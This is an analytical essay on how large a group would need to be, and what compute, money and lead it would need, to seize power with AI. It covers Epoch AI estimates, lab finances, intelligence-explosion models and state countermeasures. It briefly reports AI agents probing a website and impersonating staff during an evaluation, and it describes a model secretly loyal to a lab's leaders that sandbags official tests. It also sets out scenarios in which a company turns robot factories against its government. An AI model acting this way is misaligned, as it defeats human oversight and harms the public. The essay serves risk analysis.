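Epoch then made a second estimate from the amount of text the models produce, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of words. It estimated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's daily output matched the thinking of 80 million people over an eight-hour day. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same job. On software tasks that take a human an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which reduces the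 estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined its two calculations into a central estimate of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

That is 70 times the brain-based figure (Epoch gives the gap as about 500-fold, which doesn't fit its totals). Working hours explain a factor of three, since the 7 million work eight-hour days and the 100,000 run around the clock. Most of the rest is because each token takes so little compute. At Epoch's estimate of 100 to 600 billion operations per token, GPT-5 can match the pace of human thought with about 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than 10¹⁵. The brain is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a digital worker needs, at least for work that current models can do.

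Much of the work in a ministry or a company is still beyond AI models. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. So the 7 million is better understood as an amount of work on certain tasks than as a number of people who could take over somebody's job.

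Memory may also limit the number of agents before processing speed does. Epoch AI estimates that all the memory shipped worldwide for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open-weight ones. A single project therefore couldn't run a billion frontier-level agents in the next year or so, but several million would still be a large workforce. By comparison, Epoch guessed that the frontier labs together employed about 10,000 people in 2025, not all of them researchers.

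### Why size pays

A lab pays for a training run once, however many people use the model. A $2.3 billion run costs $2,300 per customer for a lab with a million customers, and $23 per customer for a lab with 100 million. The lab with more customers can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on a bigger run. Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern. Its compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, and 55 per cent of its revenue a year later.

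Economies of scale are more limited for AI than for ordinary software. Another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, but another customer for an AI model uses chips and electricity every day. As a lab grows, only its training and research costs per customer shrink. The cost of answering requests falls mainly when chips and methods improve, and rivals can buy many of the same chips.

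The cryptographer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gave a further reason to expect very large organisations. In many industries, large firms already have an advantage because they can spread fixed costs and absorb the monopolies that supply them. If a chip monopoly sells to an AI monopoly, each adds its own profit margin and the final customer pays both. A merged firm would supply itself at cost and sell more. Companies still stop growing at some point, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Managers hide bad news, departments fight over budgets, and somebody has to check everyone's work.

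Suppose, using invented numbers, that each worker adds $200,000 a year to a firm's output and that coordination costs $10 a year times the square of the number of workers. The firm does best with 10,000 workers, but if coordination costs fell by 90%, it would do best with 100,000. Wei Dai argues that a company staffed by copies of one AI, all trying to do what its chief executive wants, would avoid almost all the costs that come from people wanting different things. Considering only output, he sees no reason why one AI should not run the whole economy.

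A human company that grows has to hand decisions to layers of managers, and managers at each layer can resist. In the company Wei Dai describes, the person at the top could command ten times the resources without sharing any control, so the controlling group could stay small as the company grew.

His argument covers only conflicts of aims, but organisations also have to find out what is going wrong in many different places. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because this kind of knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot. AI systems could collect and process far more of it than any ministry, but some of it exists only at the place and moment something happens. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so one copy checking another catches fewer of them than a second person would.

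The argument also assumes that the copies have the same goals as the chief executive. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, during an outside firm's alignment evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. A company of a million agents that sometimes behaved like this would need a lot of supervision.

Wei Dai suspects that some countries will see the advantage and put all their productive resources under one AI that answers to a leader or a small group. These countries would then out-compete those that refused. But competition works more slowly between countries than between firms, because an inefficient country usually just gets poorer relative to its neighbours instead of going bankrupt as a firm would.

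### What small actors get cheaply

For everybody else, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the price of electricity, computing power or batteries ever fell, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Epoch measured this on tests of mathematics, science and games, so the price of using AI for office work may have fallen at a different rate. If the trend holds, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost about $6 in two years.

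An actor who uses an open-weight model doesn't have to pay to train one. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models, and anyone who downloads one can keep using it even if its developer objects to the purpose. The same chips can also run many more copies of an efficient open model than of a frontier one.

Distillation gives a small actor some of a stronger model's ability. The actor sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't have to discover for itself how to produce them. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Epoch used for GPT-5, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $10,000. In 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to get a small open-weight model to handle simple requests about as well as the OpenAI model it had learned from.

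A distilled model usually matches its teacher only on the kinds of questions the teacher was asked. The actor also needs continued access to a better model, and the supplier can watch for bulk requests and close the account. Distillation therefore lets a follower get closer to the leader cheaply, but does little to help it overtake the leader.

Cheap AI is also available to a plotter's opponents. A court, a newspaper or a rival officer can download the same open-weight model on the same day. Falling prices help a small group mainly when it uses the technology sooner than the institutions it wants to defeat, and government offices often adopt new tools slowly.

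### What a million, a billion and a hundred billion dollars buy

At the rates given earlier, frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance threefold a year. A developer training a model from scratch therefore needs about a thirteenth of today's frontier compute (4.5 × 3 = 13.5) to match the frontier model of one year ago, and about 1/180 to match the one from two years ago. The smaller the developer's budget, the further behind the frontier its model will be.

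The delays in the table are based on the assumptions that today's frontier run costs $2.3 billion and that a developer spends a third of its budget on its main run and the rest on staff, experiments and running the finished model. The number of chips is how many H100 equivalents the whole budget would rent for a year at $2 an hour each. That rate is two to three times what a chip costs a large owner per hour.

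| Budget | H100 equivalents for a year | Model it could train from scratch | Best model it could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 57 | About 3.4 years behind | Open-weight, some months behind, or a frontier model on its supplier's terms |
| $1 billion | 57,000 | About 9 months behind | The same, with far more copies |
| $100 billion | 5.7 million, if anyone had them to rent | Level with the frontier, once it had built the capacity | Its own |

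If frontier runs actually cost a quarter as much, the delays shorten by about six months. The delays lengthen if the newest methods stay secret, because only people who know those methods can get the threefold saving.

A million dollars would train a model about as capable as the first GPT-4, released in March 2023. Almost nobody with that budget would train their own, since better models are free to download. Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long software task cost between $1 and $10 with GPT-5 in October 2025, so a million dollars would have bought between 55 and 550 working years of such tasks. The same performance should now be several times cheaper. That is plenty of desk work for a small group, but it doesn't give the group authority over anyone, and a company that sells the group access to a frontier model can cut it off.

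A billion dollars is enough to replace part of a government. In the invented country of the previous section, AI did the work of 3,000 officials. If replacing each official takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the group would need one H100 per official, and renting 3,000 H100s costs about $53 million a year. Even ten chips per official would cost only $526 million. The 1,000 robot soldiers would cost about $158 million a year at the $18 an hour that Forethought cites, if robots that could do the job existed. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle for a group that wants to seize one state than getting its systems into the ministries and barracks, which a president has a much better chance of doing than a billionaire.

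The same billion would not come close to buying a monopoly on frontier AI. It would buy about 30,000 H100 equivalents outright, less than a third of what Colossus 1 had in September 2024, when it was the largest data centre in the world.

A newcomer with $100 billion could pay for a frontier lab but could not get one quickly. The 99 large data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The newcomer's 5.7 million H100 equivalents would take up about a third of that capacity, most of which already has users. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025 and will still be receiving chips under it in the summer of 2027, although it already had customers, staff and suppliers when it started. A newcomer would probably wait at least as long.

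A group with $100 billion could instead buy into an existing lab. The Paypers reports that Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of their first day of trading, so $100 billion would have bought less than 8 per cent of the company. The chief executive and his six co-founders together hold about 10 per cent. Someone who already runs a frontier lab controls resources that an outsider could not buy with $100 billion, which is one reason writers on this subject worry more about insiders.

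### Who has to keep paying

Labs at this scale rely on outside financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) describes how Anthropic financed a chip and data-centre programme that it announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. A company set up for the purpose buys the chips with the borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Google has made a similar promise for the data centres.

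These promises save money. Lenders asked for 5.75 per cent on the largest part of the chip loan, which Broadcom backs, and 8.5 per cent on a smaller part that it does not. Epoch notes that the smaller part is also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains only some of the gap. At 8.5 per cent, the $24 billion borrowed at the lower rate would have cost an extra $660 million a year in interest. Anthropic could afford that, but lenders might not have offered as much on those terms.

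By 19 November 2026 the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Other companies postponed their share offerings, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). In early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. After 5 November, the worst day of the sell-off, some were considering $1.1 trillion. To raise $100 billion, a company has to sell 5 per cent of itself at the higher value and 9 per cent at the lower.

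Anthropic still raised more than $107 billion from the public offering and private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and its shares rose 17 per cent on the first day. Epoch AI had argued in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute, and the offering was consistent with that. It was a fairly mild test, though, because buyers still wanted the strongest company in the sector. A weaker lab might have found no buyers, and a longer slump could hurt all the labs. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, which would leave the labs' richest backers with less money to invest.

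How much power investors have over a lab depends on whether it wants to keep growing. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, $107 billion would pay for its compute for more than two and a half years, even with no revenue. If the spending kept growing fourfold a year, the same money would last about thirteen months. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to satisfy customers and investors every year, but a clique that thinks its present model and chips are enough to seize power doesn't need more money from either.

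Investors would also find it hard to detect such a clique. A listed company's quarterly accounts would show a collapse in sales or a doubling of costs, but a secret $2.3 billion training run would be less than 6 per cent of a $40 billion compute bill and would look the same as any other research spending.

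## Whether one project could pull far ahead

A secret training run helps a clique only if it produces a better model than the clique's opponents can get. The size of the group needed to seize power therefore depends partly on how far ahead one AI project can get and how long it can keep its lead.

A project's lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now, and its value depends on how much progress happens in that time. In an ordinary industry, a firm six months ahead sells a slightly better product. If technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress, roughly the difference between the propeller fighters of 1941 and the stealth aircraft of 1991. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of progress in less than a decade. At that pace, six months would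 bring at least five years of ordinary progress.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that short leads could be decisive. He thought that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910, so a lead of about 30 years has sometimes been enough for world domination. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between three years and about four months would give the same advantage. One reader replied that the German tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied them. The reader also pointed out that the United States had a lead of about 30 years in Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo later wrote that his argument contained a big mistake.

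His model has at least one weak point. He imagined a project that keeps its own inventions secret while using everything others publish, so its lead consists only of what it invented itself. If the project does 5 per cent of all AI research, hiding three years of its work gives it a lead equal to less than two months of the world's combined progress. Secrecy gives a long lead only to a project that does a large share of the research or is far more productive than anyone else.

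### Why a front-runner might break away

Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* depends on the speed of the takeoff. In past technology races the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead, so a takeoff of days or weeks would probably finish before the second project began its own. Even if the two takeoffs overlapped, the leader's system could become far more capable. If capability doubles every week and the follower is ten weeks behind, the leader's system is about 1,000 times as capable. If capability doubles once a year, the same ten-week lead makes it 14 per cent more capable.

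Bostrom also thinks that a follower who watches the leader closely might need months to change its approach. In the reading group that Katja Grace ran on the book, one participant asked why a follower with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the follower might take a while to accept that its own technology had lost, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. Grace argued, however, that until a system does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from outside the project, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast during that period.

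The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book in 2014 and could not see how one small project would out-innovate everybody else. He argued that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks, each needing its own methods, so there is no single place to improve it. Industry likewise took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though someone in the year 1000 who had heard it was coming might have pictured a single blacksmith forging it. He added that if better software makes it easier to write still better software, people outside the project benefit too. A project that keeps its gains to itself also gives up the income it needs to grow.

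Hanson expected software to take centuries to rival human abilities, as programmers slowly built up libraries of separate modules. Instead, labs trained single general models on huge amounts of data, and the models improved at law, programming and chemistry together. But several labs did this at about the same time, using published methods, which supports his doubt that one project could keep the gains to itself.

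In a guest note for Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. The group can usually earn the most by selling its technology, because technology is more useful the more widely people use it. War is an exception, because sales would arm the enemy, but even then allies share technology until only a handful of blocs remain. Anyone who expects AI to put one small group on top therefore has to explain why AI is different. Grace gave the example of writing, whose lone inventor would have been unwise to keep it secret in order to seize power alone.

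In 2019, Christiano replied to Kokotajlo that a project with more compute than all its rivals combined would have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and by then would look more like a coalition of states than a project. Kokotajlo answered that a project only has to beat each rival separately, because rivals seldom combine. He gave the example of countries, where the second to tenth most powerful could probably overpower the first together but rarely try. He also thought a project could go for years without selling anything, as Google's subsidiary DeepMind had done while losing about a billion dollars a year.

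Wei Dai doubted that investors would be so patient in an economy that AI was transforming, but he thought a project could also keep its secrets by selling the results of its work without the method, as Google does with its search engine. AI labs now similarly sell answers from models whose weights they keep secret. This protection is incomplete, because rivals can train their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation.

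### How large a jump it would take

In a 2014 note included in Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, Christiano wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, an eighth of 2014 world output of about $80 trillion. Christiano said in the comments that even this would be only a modest share of total output, and that a team with a 1,000-fold increase would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. World output is now roughly $120 trillion and military spending nearly $3 trillion. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year.

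| Size the project has to match | $1 billion team, 2014 | $50 billion lab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World military spending | 1,800-fold | 60-fold |
| An eighth of world output (Christiano's estimate) | 10,000-fold | 300-fold |
| All of world output | 80,000-fold | 2,400-fold |

Bigger budgets have therefore cut the required jump by a factor of about 30. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by August. A lab with that much to spend would need a 230-fold increase. These figures probably still understate the difficulty, because a lab that produced 300 times as much code could not sell it all at today's prices, and code can't replace the food, buildings and care that make up much of world output.

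One participant in the reading group thought the estimate too demanding for a different reason. They said a project might need to overcome only the armed forces of some countries, or might steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano replied that a project that stole wealth would have to be better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of a dominant firm than to be robbed by it.

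A project that aims only for a monopoly on frontier AI needs a much smaller jump, because it is competing with other AI research rather than with the whole economy. If a lab does a fifth of the world's AI research, it has to become four times as productive to match everyone else combined, assuming that its rivals don't improve and that it can hide its results. A fourfold gain in research productivity is much less far-fetched than a 300-fold gain in everything.

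### Research that speeds itself up

Automated AI research is the main reason to expect a sizable jump. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether automated research could cause runaway progress without new chips. Better software lets the same chips run more or faster AI researchers, which then improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of software quality takes more work than the one before.

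Which effect is stronger depends on what economists call the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but the workforce is also twice as productive, so it takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

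The table shows this calculation for a leader whose first doubling takes three months. The last column compares the leader with a follower on the same path, three months behind.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Leader's advantage in software at the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 13 years | 4% |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years | 2-fold |
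| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months | 6-fold |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months | About 100-fold |

Depending on *r*, a three-month lead could give a project almost no advantage or something like the advantage Bostrom had in mind. If *r* is only slightly above 1, an explosion can occur, but a project three months ahead would not leave the others far behind. Eth and Davidson concluded from evidence on past research that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, which means that *r* could be above 1. That research was done mostly by people with growing budgets and growing numbers of chips, so it is an uncertain guide to what AI researchers would achieve with a fixed number of chips.

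The calculation also leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson consider this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. They argue that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so researchers could keep shortening both.

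Anthropic has some evidence for each side. *When AI builds itself*, the company's account of its own research, describes a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Gains like that would greatly reduce the computing time that experiments need, though a small program probably has more waste to remove than the code a lab relies on every day.

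In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and testing whether an idea works at full scale is the expensive part.

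Critics and supporters of the explosion argument differ most over how much faster labour speeds up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked 5 times as fast. According to the same article, they would need to work about 8 times as fast in the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Kokotajlo's later forecasts. Anthropic's statement implied about 40 times, since it said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the 4x gain it had observed.

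These guesses differ more than they appear to. If the same relationship held all the way up, making progress 100 times as fast would require speeding up labour 44,000-fold on Redwood's figure, a million-fold on the AI Futures Project's, and about 44 billion-fold on Anthropic's. Nobody can check that extrapolation, because the relationship could change completely once AI systems do all the research. But an *r* above 1 is far from enough for a 100-fold speed-up, which would turn a six-month lead into a 50-year one. That speed-up also requires that experiments do not hold the researchers back.

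### Whether followers copy faster too

A leader's head start also depends on how quickly others can learn what it has done. Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson argued about this in 2025, after Davidson wrote that a leading country or company would need a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson gave the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI's announcement in September 2024 included a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more compute to think, so other labs learned that the approach worked. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model with open weights.

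Kokotajlo replied that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. Even if an AI-run project makes progress 100 times faster than normal, its competitors' engineers still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to build it. He also argued that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee knows the important secrets, so nobody can sell them or take them to another company. He thought it would be much easier to stop AI systems leaking secrets than to stop a whole industry of people from doing so.

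Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he doubted that much technology spreads that way. He thought selling and publishing mattered more, and companies would still want to sell. He also saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since copiers, unlike inventors, have an existing product to study.

At this point Kokotajlo realised that they were picturing different situations. Davidson was imagining AI of similar quality on both sides, while Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superhuman AI and competitors with much worse AI or none. Suppose, for example, that copying a product takes a year of ordinary engineering and the leader advances at 100 times the normal speed. Followers without AI finish in a year, during which the leader makes 100 years of ordinary progress. Followers whose AI makes them 10 times as fast finish in about five weeks, during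 which the leader makes ten years of progress. Followers whose AI is as good as the leader's finish in less than four days, during which the leader makes one year of progress.

The dispute then depends on how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson estimated that in an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, a project six months ahead would have the equivalent of a million times as much training compute. He thought this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more skilled. He accepted that a German company using AI from a project six months behind might then copy too slowly to catch up.

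His first remaining objection was that an explosion on a fixed stock of chips must eventually run out of improvements, after which followers can catch up. His second was that several competing firms might sell access to the leading AI, so the German company could use the best system to copy what others had made with it. Kokotajlo accepted that followers might nearly catch up if the explosion ended and many slow years followed, but he expected the leader to use its advantage long before then by building factories and obstructing its rivals.

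Davidson's account is closer to the present, because the leading labs sell their best released models to almost anyone, including engineers at rival firms. That would change if a lab stopped selling its best model and used it only for its own research.

### How far apart the labs are

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests, for about a year. Since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, the lead has changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

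The time a model spends at the top can understate its lab's lead, because a lab sometimes replaces its own leading model. It can also overstate the lead, because a model can hold first place for weeks while its nearest rival scores almost the same. Neither error is likely to mean that the real lead is years rather than seven weeks.

A seven-week lead now represents more progress than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, and that the change came in April 2024. But leads have shortened by more than progress has accelerated. A year of progress at the old speed would take about six months at the new one, which is still more than three times as long as the median model now stays on top.

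All of this covers only models that the public can use. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By then the oldest was at least three months old, which is longer than most models spend at the top of the index. Outsiders who ranked the labs by their released models could therefore have missed a change in who was ahead. If every lab delays its releases by about three months, the gaps between labs stay the same, and only the gap between the labs and everyone else grows.

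### Keeping a dangerous model back

In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its ability to find weaknesses in software. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first weeks, and fixing the flaws then became harder than finding them.

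Anthropic used the model to help the software's owners. A clique that had the same model but didn't intend to help them would have known of ways into other people's systems before anyone else did. It would not have needed this advantage for long, because a coup can be over in days.

Such a capability doesn't stay exclusive for long. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity tests in October as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. So roughly half a year after a lab develops a hacking skill, anybody can download a model with comparable skill. That is a short time to build a monopoly, though the lab would have ample time to break into a ministry, especially one that takes months to install updates.

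### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

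A rapid rise in this share can have only a modest effect on speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. By the same reasoning, a 100-fold speed-up would require people to do no more than 1 per cent of the work. The argument about an explosion therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks. Anthropic says its staff are still better than Claude at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust.

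According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but was very unsure of that share. It also warned that the test scores may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check.

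In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. If the estimate was right, it took a 12-fold gain in labour to roughly double the speed of progress, which falls between the figures of the AI Futures Project and Anthropic. A 12-fold gain is far below the 300-fold increase in Christiano's updated estimate.

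The speed-up still came as a surprise. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected it to be between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to thezvi's article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

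Anthropic's public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He cited both safety and commercial sensitivity. Whatever the motive, this is the kind of secrecy Kokotajlo expected from a project in the lead, and it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic is pulling far ahead.

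A lab that doubles its speed pulls ahead only if its rivals speed up less. Suppose two labs start level, and one then works at twice the old pace and the other at one and a half times. After a year, the first has made two years of progress at the old pace and the second a year and a half, so the second would need four more months to reach the point the first has already reached. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether rival labs have sped up as much. The frequent changes at the top of the rankings suggest that the leading labs have kept similar speeds so far, but those rankings are based on released models, and a lab that had begun to pull ahead could keep its best models to itself.

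## Whether a company could act against its own government

Even a lab that had secretly pulled far ahead in AI would have no soldiers, no courts and no power to tax, and its data centres would stand on land that a government controls. Companies often defy governments in small ways, by suing them or turning down a contract. To take power from a government, a company would have to make officials unable to enforce their orders against it.

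### The private build-out

Forethought describes how a company might overpower its own government. Building a private army today takes many people a long time, so the state notices and stops it. A company that had automated AI research could then automate office work and later physical work, replacing its own staff. It would raise trillions of dollars and spend them on factories and general-purpose robots. Most of this could be legal, and many people would welcome it. In the scenario, the government eventually tries to break the company up as a monopoly. The chief executive then orders the robots to make weapons and uses them to overpower the country's leaders.

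This works only if the company can convert its factories faster than the state can react. Ordinary industry converts slowly. Ford began building its bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan in 1941 and, even with government support, did not reach its target of one aircraft an hour until 1944. Forethought expects an AI company to be much faster, because its systems could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

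The company also needs time to build the robots. If it starts with 10,000 and doubles the number every six months, it will have 1.28 million after three and a half years, roughly the number of people on active duty in the US armed forces. If the number doubles every month, it will get there in seven months, too soon for a government that takes a year to recognise the danger. The company might not need that many robots, since some coups have succeeded with a few battalions. But its weapons would have to work the first time, and it could hardly test them at scale without somebody noticing.

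A company might also gain power without weapons by becoming indispensable. In the fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger that would put 60 per cent of the country's AI compute in one firm. The proposal fails after economic models, run on AI systems built by one of the merging companies, predict a collapse.

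Real labs are far from this position. In August, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, little more than 1 per cent of the more than $5 trillion the federal government collects annually.

Secrecy might help a company against its government more than its tax payments would. Forethought pointed out in April 2025 that labs did not have to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A model secretly loyal to a lab's leaders could also deliberately do badly on official tests. Officials would then keep treating the company as an ordinary software firm while it lobbied for restrictions on its rivals.

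### What the state can do

Paul Christiano told Katja Grace's reading group that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets rather than let it rob them. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which also needs heavy investment in people and equipment. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but he would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

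The physical facts mostly support him. An army could find data centres from satellite images, as Epoch AI does, and cut off their electricity. Some sites have their own gas turbines, but the state can close the pipelines that supply them. Chips come from a few suppliers, which the state can order to stop deliveries. A company could spread its data centres over several countries, but the police in each country could still shut down the sites there.

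The state's powers differ greatly in speed, and most of them leave the company with something.

| Power | Time to take effect | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control order on a model | Hours, in June 2026 | Run the model inside the company with American staff |
| Ban on government purchases | Up to six months | Sell to everyone else |
| New tax or licence | Months or years to pass a law | Lobby against it, or pay |
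| Monopoly lawsuit | Years (about nine for the telephone company AT&T) | Carry on until the court decides |
| Raid, seizure or power cut | Hours or days after the order | Sue, or use copies of the model on chips elsewhere |

In Forethought's scenario, the government picks the monopoly lawsuit, which is the slowest of these options. If officials understood the danger, they would go to the data centres first. The build-out therefore depends on the company looking harmless until the robots are ready.

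The law also limits when the American government can seize a company. In April 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. About eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress, and he gave them back. An American president can take over an industry overnight, but a company that obeys the law has a good chance of getting its property back.

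### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how much the government depended on a lab and how hard it could punish one. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic and three other American companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Defense Department in July 2025. Anthropic later insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not let a supplier restrict any lawful use, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

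On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with it. Days earlier he had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

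Losing the contract did Anthropic little harm. By May, its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, enough to bring in the contract's full value in less than two days. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban. The order to contractors was more dangerous. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business.

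The armed forces relied on Claude. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, reports that they used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Trump gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. But by 1 May, nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon had agreed to use products from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

A government can replace a supplier this quickly only if other companies make something nearly as good, so the labs' short leads over one another protect the state. Even so, officials went on discussing sensitive work involving Anthropic's new Mythos model. A lab whose hacking model was years ahead of its rivals' would be much harder to punish.

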